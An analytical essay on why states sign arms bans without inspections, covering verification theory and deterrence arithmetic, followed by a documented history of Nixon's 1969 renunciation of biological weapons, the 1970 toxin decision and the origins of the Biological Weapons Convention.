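# Arms bans without verification and their lessons for autonomous weapons and advanced AI

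## How arms bans are checked, and why some are not

In arms control agreements, states limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. The strictest agreements are bans, under which states give up a weapon altogether. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons in this way. Its parties may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons.

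The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it on a vast scale for nearly two decades, and no inspector had the right to check. Even so, people often cite the convention as a success for scientists. In an open letter against autonomous weapons published by the Future of Life Institute (2015), AI researchers recalled that chemists and biologists had supported agreements that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons.

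These facts are hard to reconcile. An unverified ban, one that gives no body the right or the means to check whether parties obey it, may be nearly worthless. Or perhaps most parties kept a promise that some of them would have refused to make if it had required inspections. Choosing between these readings requires a theory of why states cheat and why even honest states often refuse to let anyone check.

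### The tools of verification

Compliance means doing what an agreement requires. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is complying. The difficulty of verification depends partly on what the agreement covers. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Some keep a technology from spreading, while others forbid production, cap numbers or restrict use in war. Soldiers and reporters notice gas on a battlefield, but a few litres of bacterial culture in a freezer are much harder to detect. Scharre and Lamberth nonetheless place the modern ban on biological weapons among the most successful agreements, even though some states have violated it, because they judge success by how far states restrain themselves and expect violations of almost every agreement.

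*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that a state's declared activities are what the state says they are, and that it has no undeclared ones. The division was made with computer chips in mind, but it applies to any weapon. The second task is much harder, because an inspector can count the missiles at a declared base but can't visit every building in Russia.

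Most systems of verification start from declarations, in which a state lists its relevant sites, stocks and activities. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a facility to check what its staff do there. Routine inspections go to declared sites, so a state that is competent at cheating will do it elsewhere. Challenge inspections address this problem by letting one party demand a visit to any site at short notice when it suspects another of cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the principle for long-range nuclear arms in December 1987. Lippitz and Strait (1989), two analysts at an American weapons laboratory, pointed out in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* that such inspections cannot stand alone, because something must first make the site suspect.

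Evidence of whether states are complying with an arms ban usually comes from national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. Treaty partners can make this monitoring easier. For example, one such measure under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, was opening the roofs of storage buildings.

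Confidence-building measures are the weakest tool, because states exchange information to reduce suspicion but nobody checks it. Agreements with real inspections also differ widely. *Trust but Quantify*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, lists the differences that matter as how many kinds of inspection an agreement allows, how intrusive they are, whether inspectors work for the parties or for an independent body, and whether visits happen automatically or only on request.

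### When cheating pays

Suppose a state has signed a ban and is thinking of breaking it. Let G be what it gains by getting away with cheating, compared with complying. Let p be the probability that the others find out, and L what it loses if they do. Detection deters the state only if

p × L > G.

Suppose a violator who is caught loses L = 10, in arbitrary units. If the weapon is of modest use, with a gain of G = 2, the probability of detection p must be above 0.2 to deter cheating. If G = 8, p must be above 0.8. An inspectorate that catches half of all violations would therefore protect a ban on the first weapon but not on the second. We can't judge whether a treaty is verifiable without estimating what the weapon is worth to a violator.

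This sum leaves out false alarms, and Lippitz and Strait put them in. They describe a monitoring system by two probabilities: x, that it triggers an accusation when the state cheats, and y, that it triggers none when the state complies. For the monitored state, undetected cheating is the best outcome, with a value of 1, and a false accusation the worst, with a value of 0. Between these lie accepted compliance, with value V3, and detected cheating, with value V2. The state complies only if honesty has the higher expected value, which works out as

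x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1.

With no false alarms (y = 1), this is the simple rule again, where G is 1 − V3 and L is 1 − V2. With false alarms, a system that catches more cheats can be worse at deterring them. If V3 = 0.7 and V2 = 0.3, figures chosen only for illustration, a system that catches nine cheats in ten but also wrongly flags half of all honest states scores 0.98, and the state cheats because complying does little to protect it from blame. A system that catches seven cheats in ten and wrongly flags one honest state in ten scores 1.12, and the state complies.

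A party that intends to comply gains from joining a ban only if B > q × H, where B is the benefit it gets from the others' restraint, q is the chance that one of them cheats it, and H is the harm of facing a secret arsenal unprepared. If B = 3 and H = 20, q must be below 0.15. Good inspections help by lowering q, but a low H works just as well. A government that expects little harm from the weapon, or has another way to respond to it, can therefore reasonably sign a ban that nobody can check, even if it recognizes that other signatories might cheat.

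### After detection

All of this takes L as given. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked where it comes from. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, he argued that the risk of detection will not stop a violator who expects to gain even if caught. He brought the argument to a wider public in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" In his view, the injured states have to impose the penalty themselves, and a cheat will study how to escape it as carefully as how to escape the inspectors.

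*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reexamines Iklé's argument. Iklé distinguished two military responses to a violation. Restorative measures return the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement. Punitive measures add new military spending and end negotiated restraint, so that the violator ends up worse off than if it had never cheated. Restoration alone deters hardly anyone. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the terms of the sum above, restoration makes L roughly equal to G, so p × L is less than G for any p below 1, however much inspection improves.

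Punishment does repair the damage from a violation, but it also burdens the state that punishes. Iklé described a "double sacrifice", a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper arms race, which he doubted governments would make. The injured state might not want to jeopardise its long-term policies over one violation, and he thought world opinion was too short-lived to punish the violator.

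The record Roberts assembled is more mixed than Iklé's pessimism would suggest. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to shift North Korea's position in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s, though the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iklé, writing about two blocs, hardly considered that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Roberts found that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's cheating and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Governments may also doubt the evidence of a violation. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, in the "Yellow Rain" affair, many friendly governments did not believe it. Roberts points out that governments can find it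 more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

To be useful, verification must also detect serious cheating early enough for the other parties to respond (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The danger is breakout, a fast move from apparent compliance to a usable banned capability. If breakout takes weeks, an inspectorate that needs a year to reach a finding adds little to L, however reliable the finding is.

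### What else an inspector sees

If more inspection means a higher p, states that sincerely want a ban should welcome inspectors, but mostly they have not. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers the best-known explanation, which is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles has also seen how someone might attack the base. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why rivals keep arming, even though arming is expensive and they could in principle save the money by agreeing on whatever outcome their arms race would produce. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by opening its territory.

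In their model, one state might arm while another watches it, and the first chooses whether to open up. A deal requires enough openness for the threat of detection to deter cheating. This minimum rises with the value of the weapon and the speed at which the state could build it. Openness must also stay below the point at which the watching state has learned so much that it would gain more by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the bargain. When the minimum is higher than this maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would gain from one. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, there would be no maximum, and a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

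Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a hidden stock changes the balance far more when the other side has none. By this reasoning, a total ban is harder to police than a ceiling.

Their cases show the mechanism in quite different settings. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection because its stocks were so low that only secrecy protected its forces; the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Yet Britain joined the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and had no inspectors. It needed none because a battleship takes years to build and spies could see it on the slipway. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspections on the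 same terms. The two countries concluded the INF Treaty after negotiators narrowed inspectors' access and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

Baker and colleagues note that when a state refuses to cooperate with verification, others can presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. American officials drew that inference about Saddam Hussein's Iraq. But the office that had concealed his weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. By Coe and Vaynman's account, he had suspended the programmes by 1996 and blocked the most intrusive inspections to stay alive.

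It is debatable how much this trade-off explains. The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Officials worried about spying in all of them, but that does not prove the worry decided the outcome. An older school of thought treats domestic politics as the main explanation. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home have something to object to only because the inspections a rival will accept are too weak. Daley's account of the 1963 nuclear test ban talks somewhat weakens their case. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over the number of inspection visits. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Espionage was a real concern, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks on a full ban failed, and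 the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that nearly all military technology is dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends, so the label alone does not explain the difference. They coded 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The second property matters because inspectors of a widely used technology see a great deal that lies outside the agreement.

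| | Narrow use | Use throughout the forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: satellites sufficed at first, and later treaties added inspectors | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: national intelligence, or visits with tight limits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953: almost no agreements |

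Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Checking there requires close access, which reveals too much. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons ran into both problems in the late 1970s and the 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could find no way to show that it was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures from cooperative monitoring could create an unacceptable risk. Nuclear energy is just as ambiguous, since one enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but it is separate from the rest of a country's industry and army. In 1967 West German officials feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets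 from their nuclear plants, but they worried little about what inspectors might learn beyond those plants.

The two studies, which share an author, disagree about why American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but succeeded in limiting them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the rockets and their launch sites. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and pads, but by the 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space launchers had grown larger and stood at well-known sites. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, which favours the second explanation, though silos made missiles easier to identify only if the other side could photograph them.

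Biotechnology is the awkward entry in the table because a ban exists. Vaynman and Volpe count the BWC as support for their theory because its verification problems left it a flawed institution. That is reasonable if the theory concerns agreements that states can check, but it does less to explain why governments signed the BWC anyway. For technologies in the dead zone, which they expect to include AI, they suggest rules on what states do instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that under such rules nobody can respond until the damage is done.

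### How many agreements have any oversight

Treaties without inspectors are less unusual than the Soviet case suggests. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the Uppsala centre's database into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. At the third, parties can raise concerns with one another but have no binding mechanism. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements.

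They also found that new verified agreements had nearly stopped, with 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures are best taken as rough, because they come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 at which about 60 professionals, young researchers and students worked on the database. The sorting looks imprecise in places. For instance, Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, but the superpowers checked compliance with their own satellites. A count of treaties also gives a minor regional pact the same weight as a global ban, and it cannot show whether the unmonitored agreements fared worse than the others. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries,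 Negotiations, and Agreements* lists a fuller study of verification since the nineteenth century as forthcoming.

Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to the end of a rare political condition, mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. Coe and Vaynman would dispute the role of trust, because they argue that sufficient monitoring makes it unnecessary. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, offers a simpler explanation. During the 1990s, many people who had strongly advocated binding treaties turned to joint projects for reducing nuclear dangers and to voluntary transparency, because they expected quicker results.

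## The American renunciation of 1969: scientists' advocacy and state strategy

On 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its biological work to defence. He did not wait for other states to do the same, and he had no way of checking whether the Soviet Union would. Negotiators agreed the Biological Weapons Convention soon afterwards. To explain why governments signed this unverified ban, we therefore have to start with why the United States was willing to disarm without a treaty.

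Accounts differ on why the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. One credits scientists with persuading the government. Ariel Conn, introducing the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), described Meselson, a Harvard biologist, as instrumental in creating the Biological Weapons Convention. The other emphasizes state strategy. In *Biological warfare*, a review for *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2000, Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological arms, argued that Nixon had probably wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon, deflect criticism of the Vietnam War and protect a chemical arsenal that the Pentagon valued more. The administration's declassified papers allow at least a partial test of both accounts.

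### One label for two programmes

The American programme began in 1942 but had only recently produced a complete arsenal. By the late 1960s, according to Tucker, the Army held two lethal bacteria (anthrax and tularemia), three agents that cause incapacitating illness, and two toxins (poisons made by living organisms). It stored them in bomblets, spray tanks and other munitions at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Its main laboratories were at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In trials over the Pacific in 1964, a jet released clouds of infectious bacteria from a spray tank. The largest cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

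The public knew little of this and was angry mainly about chemicals. In March 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong, and sheep on the neighbouring range began to die. Tucker puts the dead at 3,000, while another count, which includes injured animals, exceeds 6,000. In Vietnam, American forces were spraying herbicides such as Agent Orange and using tear gas in combat. Critics argued that this violated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had signed the protocol but not ratified it.

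None of this involved germ weapons. But officials and journalists spoke of chemical and biological warfare, or "CBW", as if it were a single activity, so a scandal in one programme damaged the other.

On 30 April 1969, three months into the new administration, Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate review of the chemical and biological warfare programmes. He was concerned about their structure, the policy behind them and "our public posture vis-à-vis chemical and biological warfare activities". Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a collection of the declassified papers, notes that Laird expected criticism to grow. His request carried unusual weight because he ran the department that owned the weapons.

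### From Laird's request to Nixon's statement

Kissinger replied on 9 May that he shared the concern. On 28 May, in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59, 1969), he asked the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the president's science adviser and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to examine the whole subject. They were to assess the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the weapons, the aims of research and the case for ratifying the Geneva Protocol.

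The Pentagon was slow to contribute, and Kissinger moved the deadline from early September to 5 October. The document list in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* suggests that Laird closely supervised his department's contribution. He told an assistant secretary to consult him while the papers were being drafted and reminded him in a handwritten note that Laird himself had requested the study. That summer he also told his staff to stop using the term CBW because it combined two separate programmes.

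Washington was also under diplomatic pressure to decide soon. The Soviet Union had put proposals on chemical and biological weapons before the UN General Assembly, and Britain had a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the UN, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington still had no position.

On 30 October the agencies' representatives met for 90 minutes in the White House Situation Room. According to minutes published by the Nixon Library (2019), they sent back a draft report listing eleven issues to be regrouped under biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol, with its awkward questions about tear gas and herbicides. On biological weapons, Kissinger offered three choices. The United States could keep a full arsenal, including lethal agents, with an option to use it first; keep only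 incapacitating agents; or keep only research and development.

By then every agency opposed keeping the full arsenal, with the possible exception of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. According to the National Security Council staff's summary of agency views for the meeting, keeping the weapons would do unacceptable political damage with no military advantage to offset it. On 17 November the State Department's Ronald Spiers advised Secretary of State William Rogers to support Laird's position, which was to keep research and testing only for defence and as a guard against technological surprise.

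The National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defence officials, met on 18 November. Most of the discussion concerned chemical weapons, which suggests that the biological question was close to settled before the meeting. A week later Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, lethal or not, support the aims of the British draft, and ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol. It would keep its chemical weapons, but only for retaliation.

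The National Security Council's formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), adopted the wording Laird had wanted. Its first numbered paragraph required officials to stop using the term CBW and refer instead to "The Chemical Warfare Program" and "The Biological Research Program". The order still allowed research into offensive uses where this was necessary to design defences, an exception that an outsider would have found very hard to police.

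### What the scientists did

Meselson came to the subject in the summer of 1963, as a consultant to the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled touring Fort Detrick, where a colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high with fake windows. The colonel said the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson decided that this was the best possible argument against making them. He reasoned that a country that could afford nuclear weapons should want mass killing to stay expensive, and would be foolish to show others how to do it cheaply.

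For years the argument did not change policy. The agency's director tried to interest the White House, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that his staff were too busy. Meselson then encouraged scientists to sign a petition to President Johnson, and more than 5,000 did. The petition opposed any future development of biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), but Johnson left the programme in place.

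The change of president was very lucky for Meselson, because Nixon chose Kissinger as his adviser. Meselson and Kissinger had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard, eaten at the same lunch table and commiserated over their divorces. After the appointment, they ran into each other on a ramp at Boston airport, and Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?" Meselson promised to write him some papers. He also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's thriller about a deadly organism from space, and Kissinger later told Meselson that reading it had made Nixon interested in biological weapons.

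The dates limit how much this story can explain. In the index of letters in the Meselson CBW Archive's *1969*, Kissinger's note of thanks for the novel is dated 23 June, nearly four weeks after he ordered the review and nearly eight weeks after Laird asked for it. The index also lists a letter at the end of July from Michael Guhin, of Kissinger's staff, to Meselson about a proposed paper on the Geneva Protocol. Meselson finished a thirteen-page paper on that subject in September. The conversation at the airport may have given Kissinger an idea sooner, but the documented influence came during a review that the Pentagon had already requested.

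Other scientists also took their views to Kissinger. On 25 August Joseph Slater of the Salk Institute wrote to him about a private meeting of experts. In the letter, now in the Meselson CBW Archive (1969), Slater reported their view that biological agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, while a limited chemical deterrent might be reasonable. They also worried that ratifying the Geneva Protocol with an exception for non-lethal gases might encourage large-scale experiments with such gases in the United States and elsewhere. A defense secretary with a chemical arsenal to protect could easily accept their view of biological weapons.

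The most direct scientific advice came from inside the government. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee finished a study that summer, and on 22 October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pressed its conclusions on Kissinger. The panel wanted the United States to renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the stockpile and build no new one. But it would have kept the production plants on standby, which would have preserved a means of breakout. Nixon gave up that option too. By July 1970 the Pentagon was planning to hand the Pine Bluff plant and the Fort Detrick laboratories to the civilian health department.

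In this respect the president went further than his scientific advisers had asked, which is hard to reconcile with the view that scientists persuaded a reluctant government to act.

### Why the government could afford it

The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons to retaliate for an attack on its cities, so biological weapons added little to its deterrent. They were also poorly suited to the battlefield, because troops who inhale bacteria can keep fighting until they fall ill, often days later. In his public explanation, Nixon added that biological weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and he warned of global epidemics.

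Tucker regards these stated reasons as "demonstrably false". Field trials had shown that the clouds behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions, and none of the agents in the American stockpile spread from person to person. His point about epidemics is strong, but his point about predictability is weaker. Even if an army could predict where a cloud would go, it might gain little from using it, since the delay before symptoms remained a serious drawback in any fast-moving war.

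Officials and scientists argued both that the weapons were of little use and that it would be dangerous for others to have them. These claims are compatible because the weapons' value depended on who owned them. A nuclear power gained little from anthrax, but a country without nuclear weapons might gain what Tucker, using a common phrase, calls a "poor man's atomic bomb". In his reading, Nixon was sending other governments a deliberately misleading message that these weapons had little military value and were not worth the effort. This was close to Meselson's argument of 1963, though Meselson wanted to say openly why the spread of such weapons would hurt the United States.

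Renunciation also helped the chemical programme. As long as the public thought of chemical and biological weapons as one thing, every protest against biological weapons was also a protest against nerve gas. Once biological weapons were renounced, Laird could present chemical weapons as an ordinary deterrent. In a memorandum of 9 December he explained the differences between the two to the rest of the government and argued that joint chemical and biological warfare was inconceivable. He also mentioned the "potential humanitarian dividends" of using separate names.

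Nixon also stood to gain credit for the decision. DuBridge had urged him to publicise it widely, to counter a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy, and Nixon was keen to do so. According to the diary of H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff on this and other achievements and say that Johnson could not have managed them. Wampler observes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. It was evidently useful publicity in 1969, but neither man seems to have considered it one of the presidency's major strategic choices.

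### The Joint Chiefs' objection

The Joint Chiefs objected that the United States could not verify what its enemies were doing, and that if it disbanded its own programme, it might face a Soviet arsenal it had never detected.

When Meselson asked the CIA in 1963 what it knew about other countries' biological weapons programmes, he found suspicions but very little hard knowledge. The 1969 review did not improve the intelligence, though its participants agreed that the country needed better. The United States renounced biological weapons knowing that it could not tell what the Soviet Union had, and the first annual report after the renunciation, in February 1971, still described the intelligence on Soviet and Chinese programmes as inadequate.

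But this was not a reason for the United States to keep its own biological weapons. A government can accept the risk of being cheated if it expects little harm, and here the harm looked small because nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack as well as biological weapons could. A covert attack is harder to deter. Tucker points out that biological agents suit sabotage and that a victim might mistake the outbreak for a natural one. But a government that cannot identify its attacker cannot retaliate with any weapon, including anthrax. Nixon kept the masks, vaccines, detectors and spies, which all help against a hidden programme.

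Some writers have sided with the Chiefs because the Soviet programme carried on after Nixon's decision. Ed Regis called the decision naive and a grand political failure for this reason. Tucker, reviewing Regis's history *The Biology of Doom*, found this too harsh. He thought that many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept treating them as legitimate. Neither man can prove his case, because nobody can observe programmes that governments never started. But Regis has to explain how an American stockpile would have stopped the Soviet one, when the two had existed side by side for decades.

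The renunciation proved hard to enforce even at home, where the American government failed to check on one of its own agencies. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church learned that, despite Nixon's orders, the CIA had kept a small store of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax and some shellfish toxin.

### The toxin decision as a test

Nixon's statement in November left out toxins, and within weeks the agencies were arguing about them. Toxins resemble chemicals in that they do not reproduce, but in 1969 the only practical way to make them in quantity was to grow the organisms that produce them. The Army could keep toxins only if they counted as chemical weapons, because Nixon had already given up biological weapons.

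The military had little at stake. In December Guhin reported to Kissinger that the stock consisted of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating bacterial toxin, and tiny research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs considered only the incapacitating toxin worth further development. The episode is therefore a good place to look for the influence of an outside adviser, because his advice had fewer strategic considerations to compete with.

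Kissinger ordered a second review on 31 December, and the agencies settled on three options.

| | What the United States would give up | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| **Option I** | Nothing: it could develop and stockpile toxins made by any method | The Joint Chiefs |
| **Option II** | Toxins made by living organisms, but not those made by chemical synthesis | Laird's office, DuBridge and, by Meselson's account, Kissinger |
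| **Option III** | All toxins, except for defensive research | The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and, by Meselson's account, the State Department |

On 20 January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson, 1970). He thought the government should ask which policy served its aims rather than settle the question by definition, and he considered three of those aims in turn.

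He began with military need. Nerve gas acts quickly, penetrates the skin and can contaminate ground for days, whereas toxins often act slowly and a gas mask alone gives good protection against them. The official case for keeping chemical weapons was that American retaliation would force enemy troops into the same clumsy suits that their own gas had forced on Americans. Toxins would force them only into masks. More powerful poisons would not save much transport either. Large-scale chemical operations in Europe would need tens of tons of nerve gas munitions a day, while American forces in Vietnam were already using thousands of tons of ordinary munitions. Suppose an army fires 3,000 tons of munitions a day, including 30 tons of nerve gas munitions. Replacing the gas with a toxin ten times as potent would save 27 tons, less than one per cent of the load.

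His next aim was to stop such weapons from spreading, and for this he returned to the argument of 1963. The United States was rich enough to overwhelm an enemy with conventional shells, and few other countries were. Toxins could cover large areas cheaply, so poorer states would want them if anyone showed that they worked. A toxin programme would also keep secret laboratories open at Fort Detrick and a production plant running at Pine Bluff. Without one, the country could demilitarise the plant and do its defensive research with little or no secrecy, and advocates of biological weapons abroad would lose their oldest excuse, that the other side was making them. This openness, which no treaty would require, would give other governments some evidence that the renunciation was real.

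The last aim was the president's authority and credibility. Meselson quoted a *Washington Post* editorial of 9 January on Nixon: "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism." Meselson warned that a toxin programme would take away the initiative the president had gained and breed cynicism among people who would otherwise support him.

By Meselson's account, Nixon and Kissinger were in Key Biscayne, Florida, with a decision paper that had a box for each option, but Kissinger's staff could not find Meselson's memo. Kissinger rang Meselson, who was out at dinner, and then Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist and friend of both men, who could not find his copy either. Late that evening Kissinger rang Doty again to say that the memo had turned up and the president had chosen to prohibit all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on credibility had mattered to Nixon,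 and that nobody cared much about toxins.

The archives support much of this account. Nixon chose Option III in an order dated 20 February 1970, and the agencies' positions were broadly as Meselson remembered them. A memorandum of 12 February from David Packard, Laird's deputy, supported research into synthesizing toxins, which the United States could not yet do. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using both methods.

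Meselson's memory has drifted in places. In the interview he quotes the *Post* as asking how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism, which would make no sense, since Nixon had not renounced nerve gas. He also recalls that the British wanted to keep toxins out of their treaty, but his own 1970 paper reports that they were willing to add them. These slips are minor, but they are a reason for care about why Nixon decided as he did, since that part of the story depends most on memory. The source for it is Meselson's recollection of what Kissinger told him about the president.

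Kissinger had also heard the credibility argument from Gerard Smith. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Smith, 1970) recommended Option III to him on almost the same grounds. Smith found the case for retaliating with toxins unpersuasive and the political damage far too great. He wrote that keeping the option would undermine the good impression and even the credibility of the November announcement, and make it harder to win support for the British draft. Smith may have read Meselson's paper, which Meselson had sent to several people concerned with the question, or he may have reached the same conclusion on his own. An editorial writer had published the essential point before either of them.

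Scientists also disagreed among themselves. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, preferred Option II, which he thought would satisfy most critics and leave the Pentagon free to work on synthetic toxins. He had already told Kissinger that toxins were chemicals, because biological agents are defined by their ability to replicate. That definition is biologically sound, but it led to the weaker policy.

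It is fairer to say that Meselson had a real chance of swaying the toxin decision than to credit the end of the programme to "one man", as Statecraft's introduction does. The agencies were divided, the president was nearly indifferent and the best argument was political. Had the president chosen Option II, the United States would have lost little in practice, but it would have entered the treaty negotiations defending a right to make botulinum toxin in a chemical plant, and the convention might well have covered germs alone.

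### Would it have happened anyway?

The strategic account does not easily explain the timing. The United States had possessed a powerful nuclear deterrent since the 1950s, and anthrax took as long to make a soldier ill in 1959 as in 1969, yet the biological programme grew throughout that period. If national interest alone had produced the renunciation, it should have come years earlier. Governments sometimes need help to recognise their interests, and Meselson had been pointing out since 1963 that the United States would benefit from giving up biological weapons.

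The advocacy account has the opposite problem. Meselson had his main argument in 1963, and the petition with thousands of signatures went to Johnson, but neither moved the White House. By 1969 the critics had the sheep deaths and the Vietnam War to point to, Congress was paying attention, and Laird, the new defense secretary, wanted to act before the controversy grew. Scientists helped create that pressure by testifying, writing to senators and talking to reporters, so Laird's motive came partly from their work. But Laird put the question on the government's agenda himself, to protect his department.

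If Meselson had stayed out of the debate, Laird would still have asked for a review, the science panel would still have reported, and by October nearly every agency would probably still have opposed keeping the weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the papers on multilateral arms control describes Nixon and Kissinger as reacting mostly favourably to proposals on which the arms control and military bureaucracies already agreed. The decision of November 1969 fits that pattern, and I think it would very likely have survived Meselson's absence, though the toxin decision might not have. Removing every scientist, including the government's own panel, is a much larger change, because the Joint Chiefs would then have faced no authoritative technical judgement that the stockpile was dispensable.

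The renunciation is harder to imagine without Laird. A review of some sort would probably have happened anyway, since the UN was debating the subject and Yost needed instructions. But a defense secretary who sided with the Joint Chiefs would have changed its outcome. Meselson guessed that Kissinger took the middle position on toxins because he did not want to fight Laird, whom he needed on other issues. If Kissinger was reluctant to fight Laird over a few hundred pounds of toxin, he would have been unlikely to fight him over the entire biological arsenal.

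For the last counterfactual, in which the armed forces prized the weapon, chemical weapons offer a real comparison from the same year. Public anger over chemicals was greater, since nerve gas had killed the sheep and the herbicides and tear gas were in daily use. Much of Meselson's correspondence in 1969 was about tear gas and the Geneva Protocol. On these subjects the scientists had the same access to Kissinger and a stronger public case, but they won far less. Nixon kept the nerve gas for retaliation. In July 1970 Kissinger advised him to tell the Senate that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. The Senate had still not ratified the Protocol when Nixon's first term ended.

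## The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972: why it had no inspections

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons more than a year before Nixon renounced them. In July 1968 Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, told the disarmament committee in Geneva that the Geneva Protocol needed strengthening. The protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but left states free to make and store them. Mulley wanted to handle the two kinds of weapon separately, because going further on chemical weapons looked harder and international opinion about them was less clear. He submitted a working paper in August 1968 and a full draft convention on 10 July 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces.

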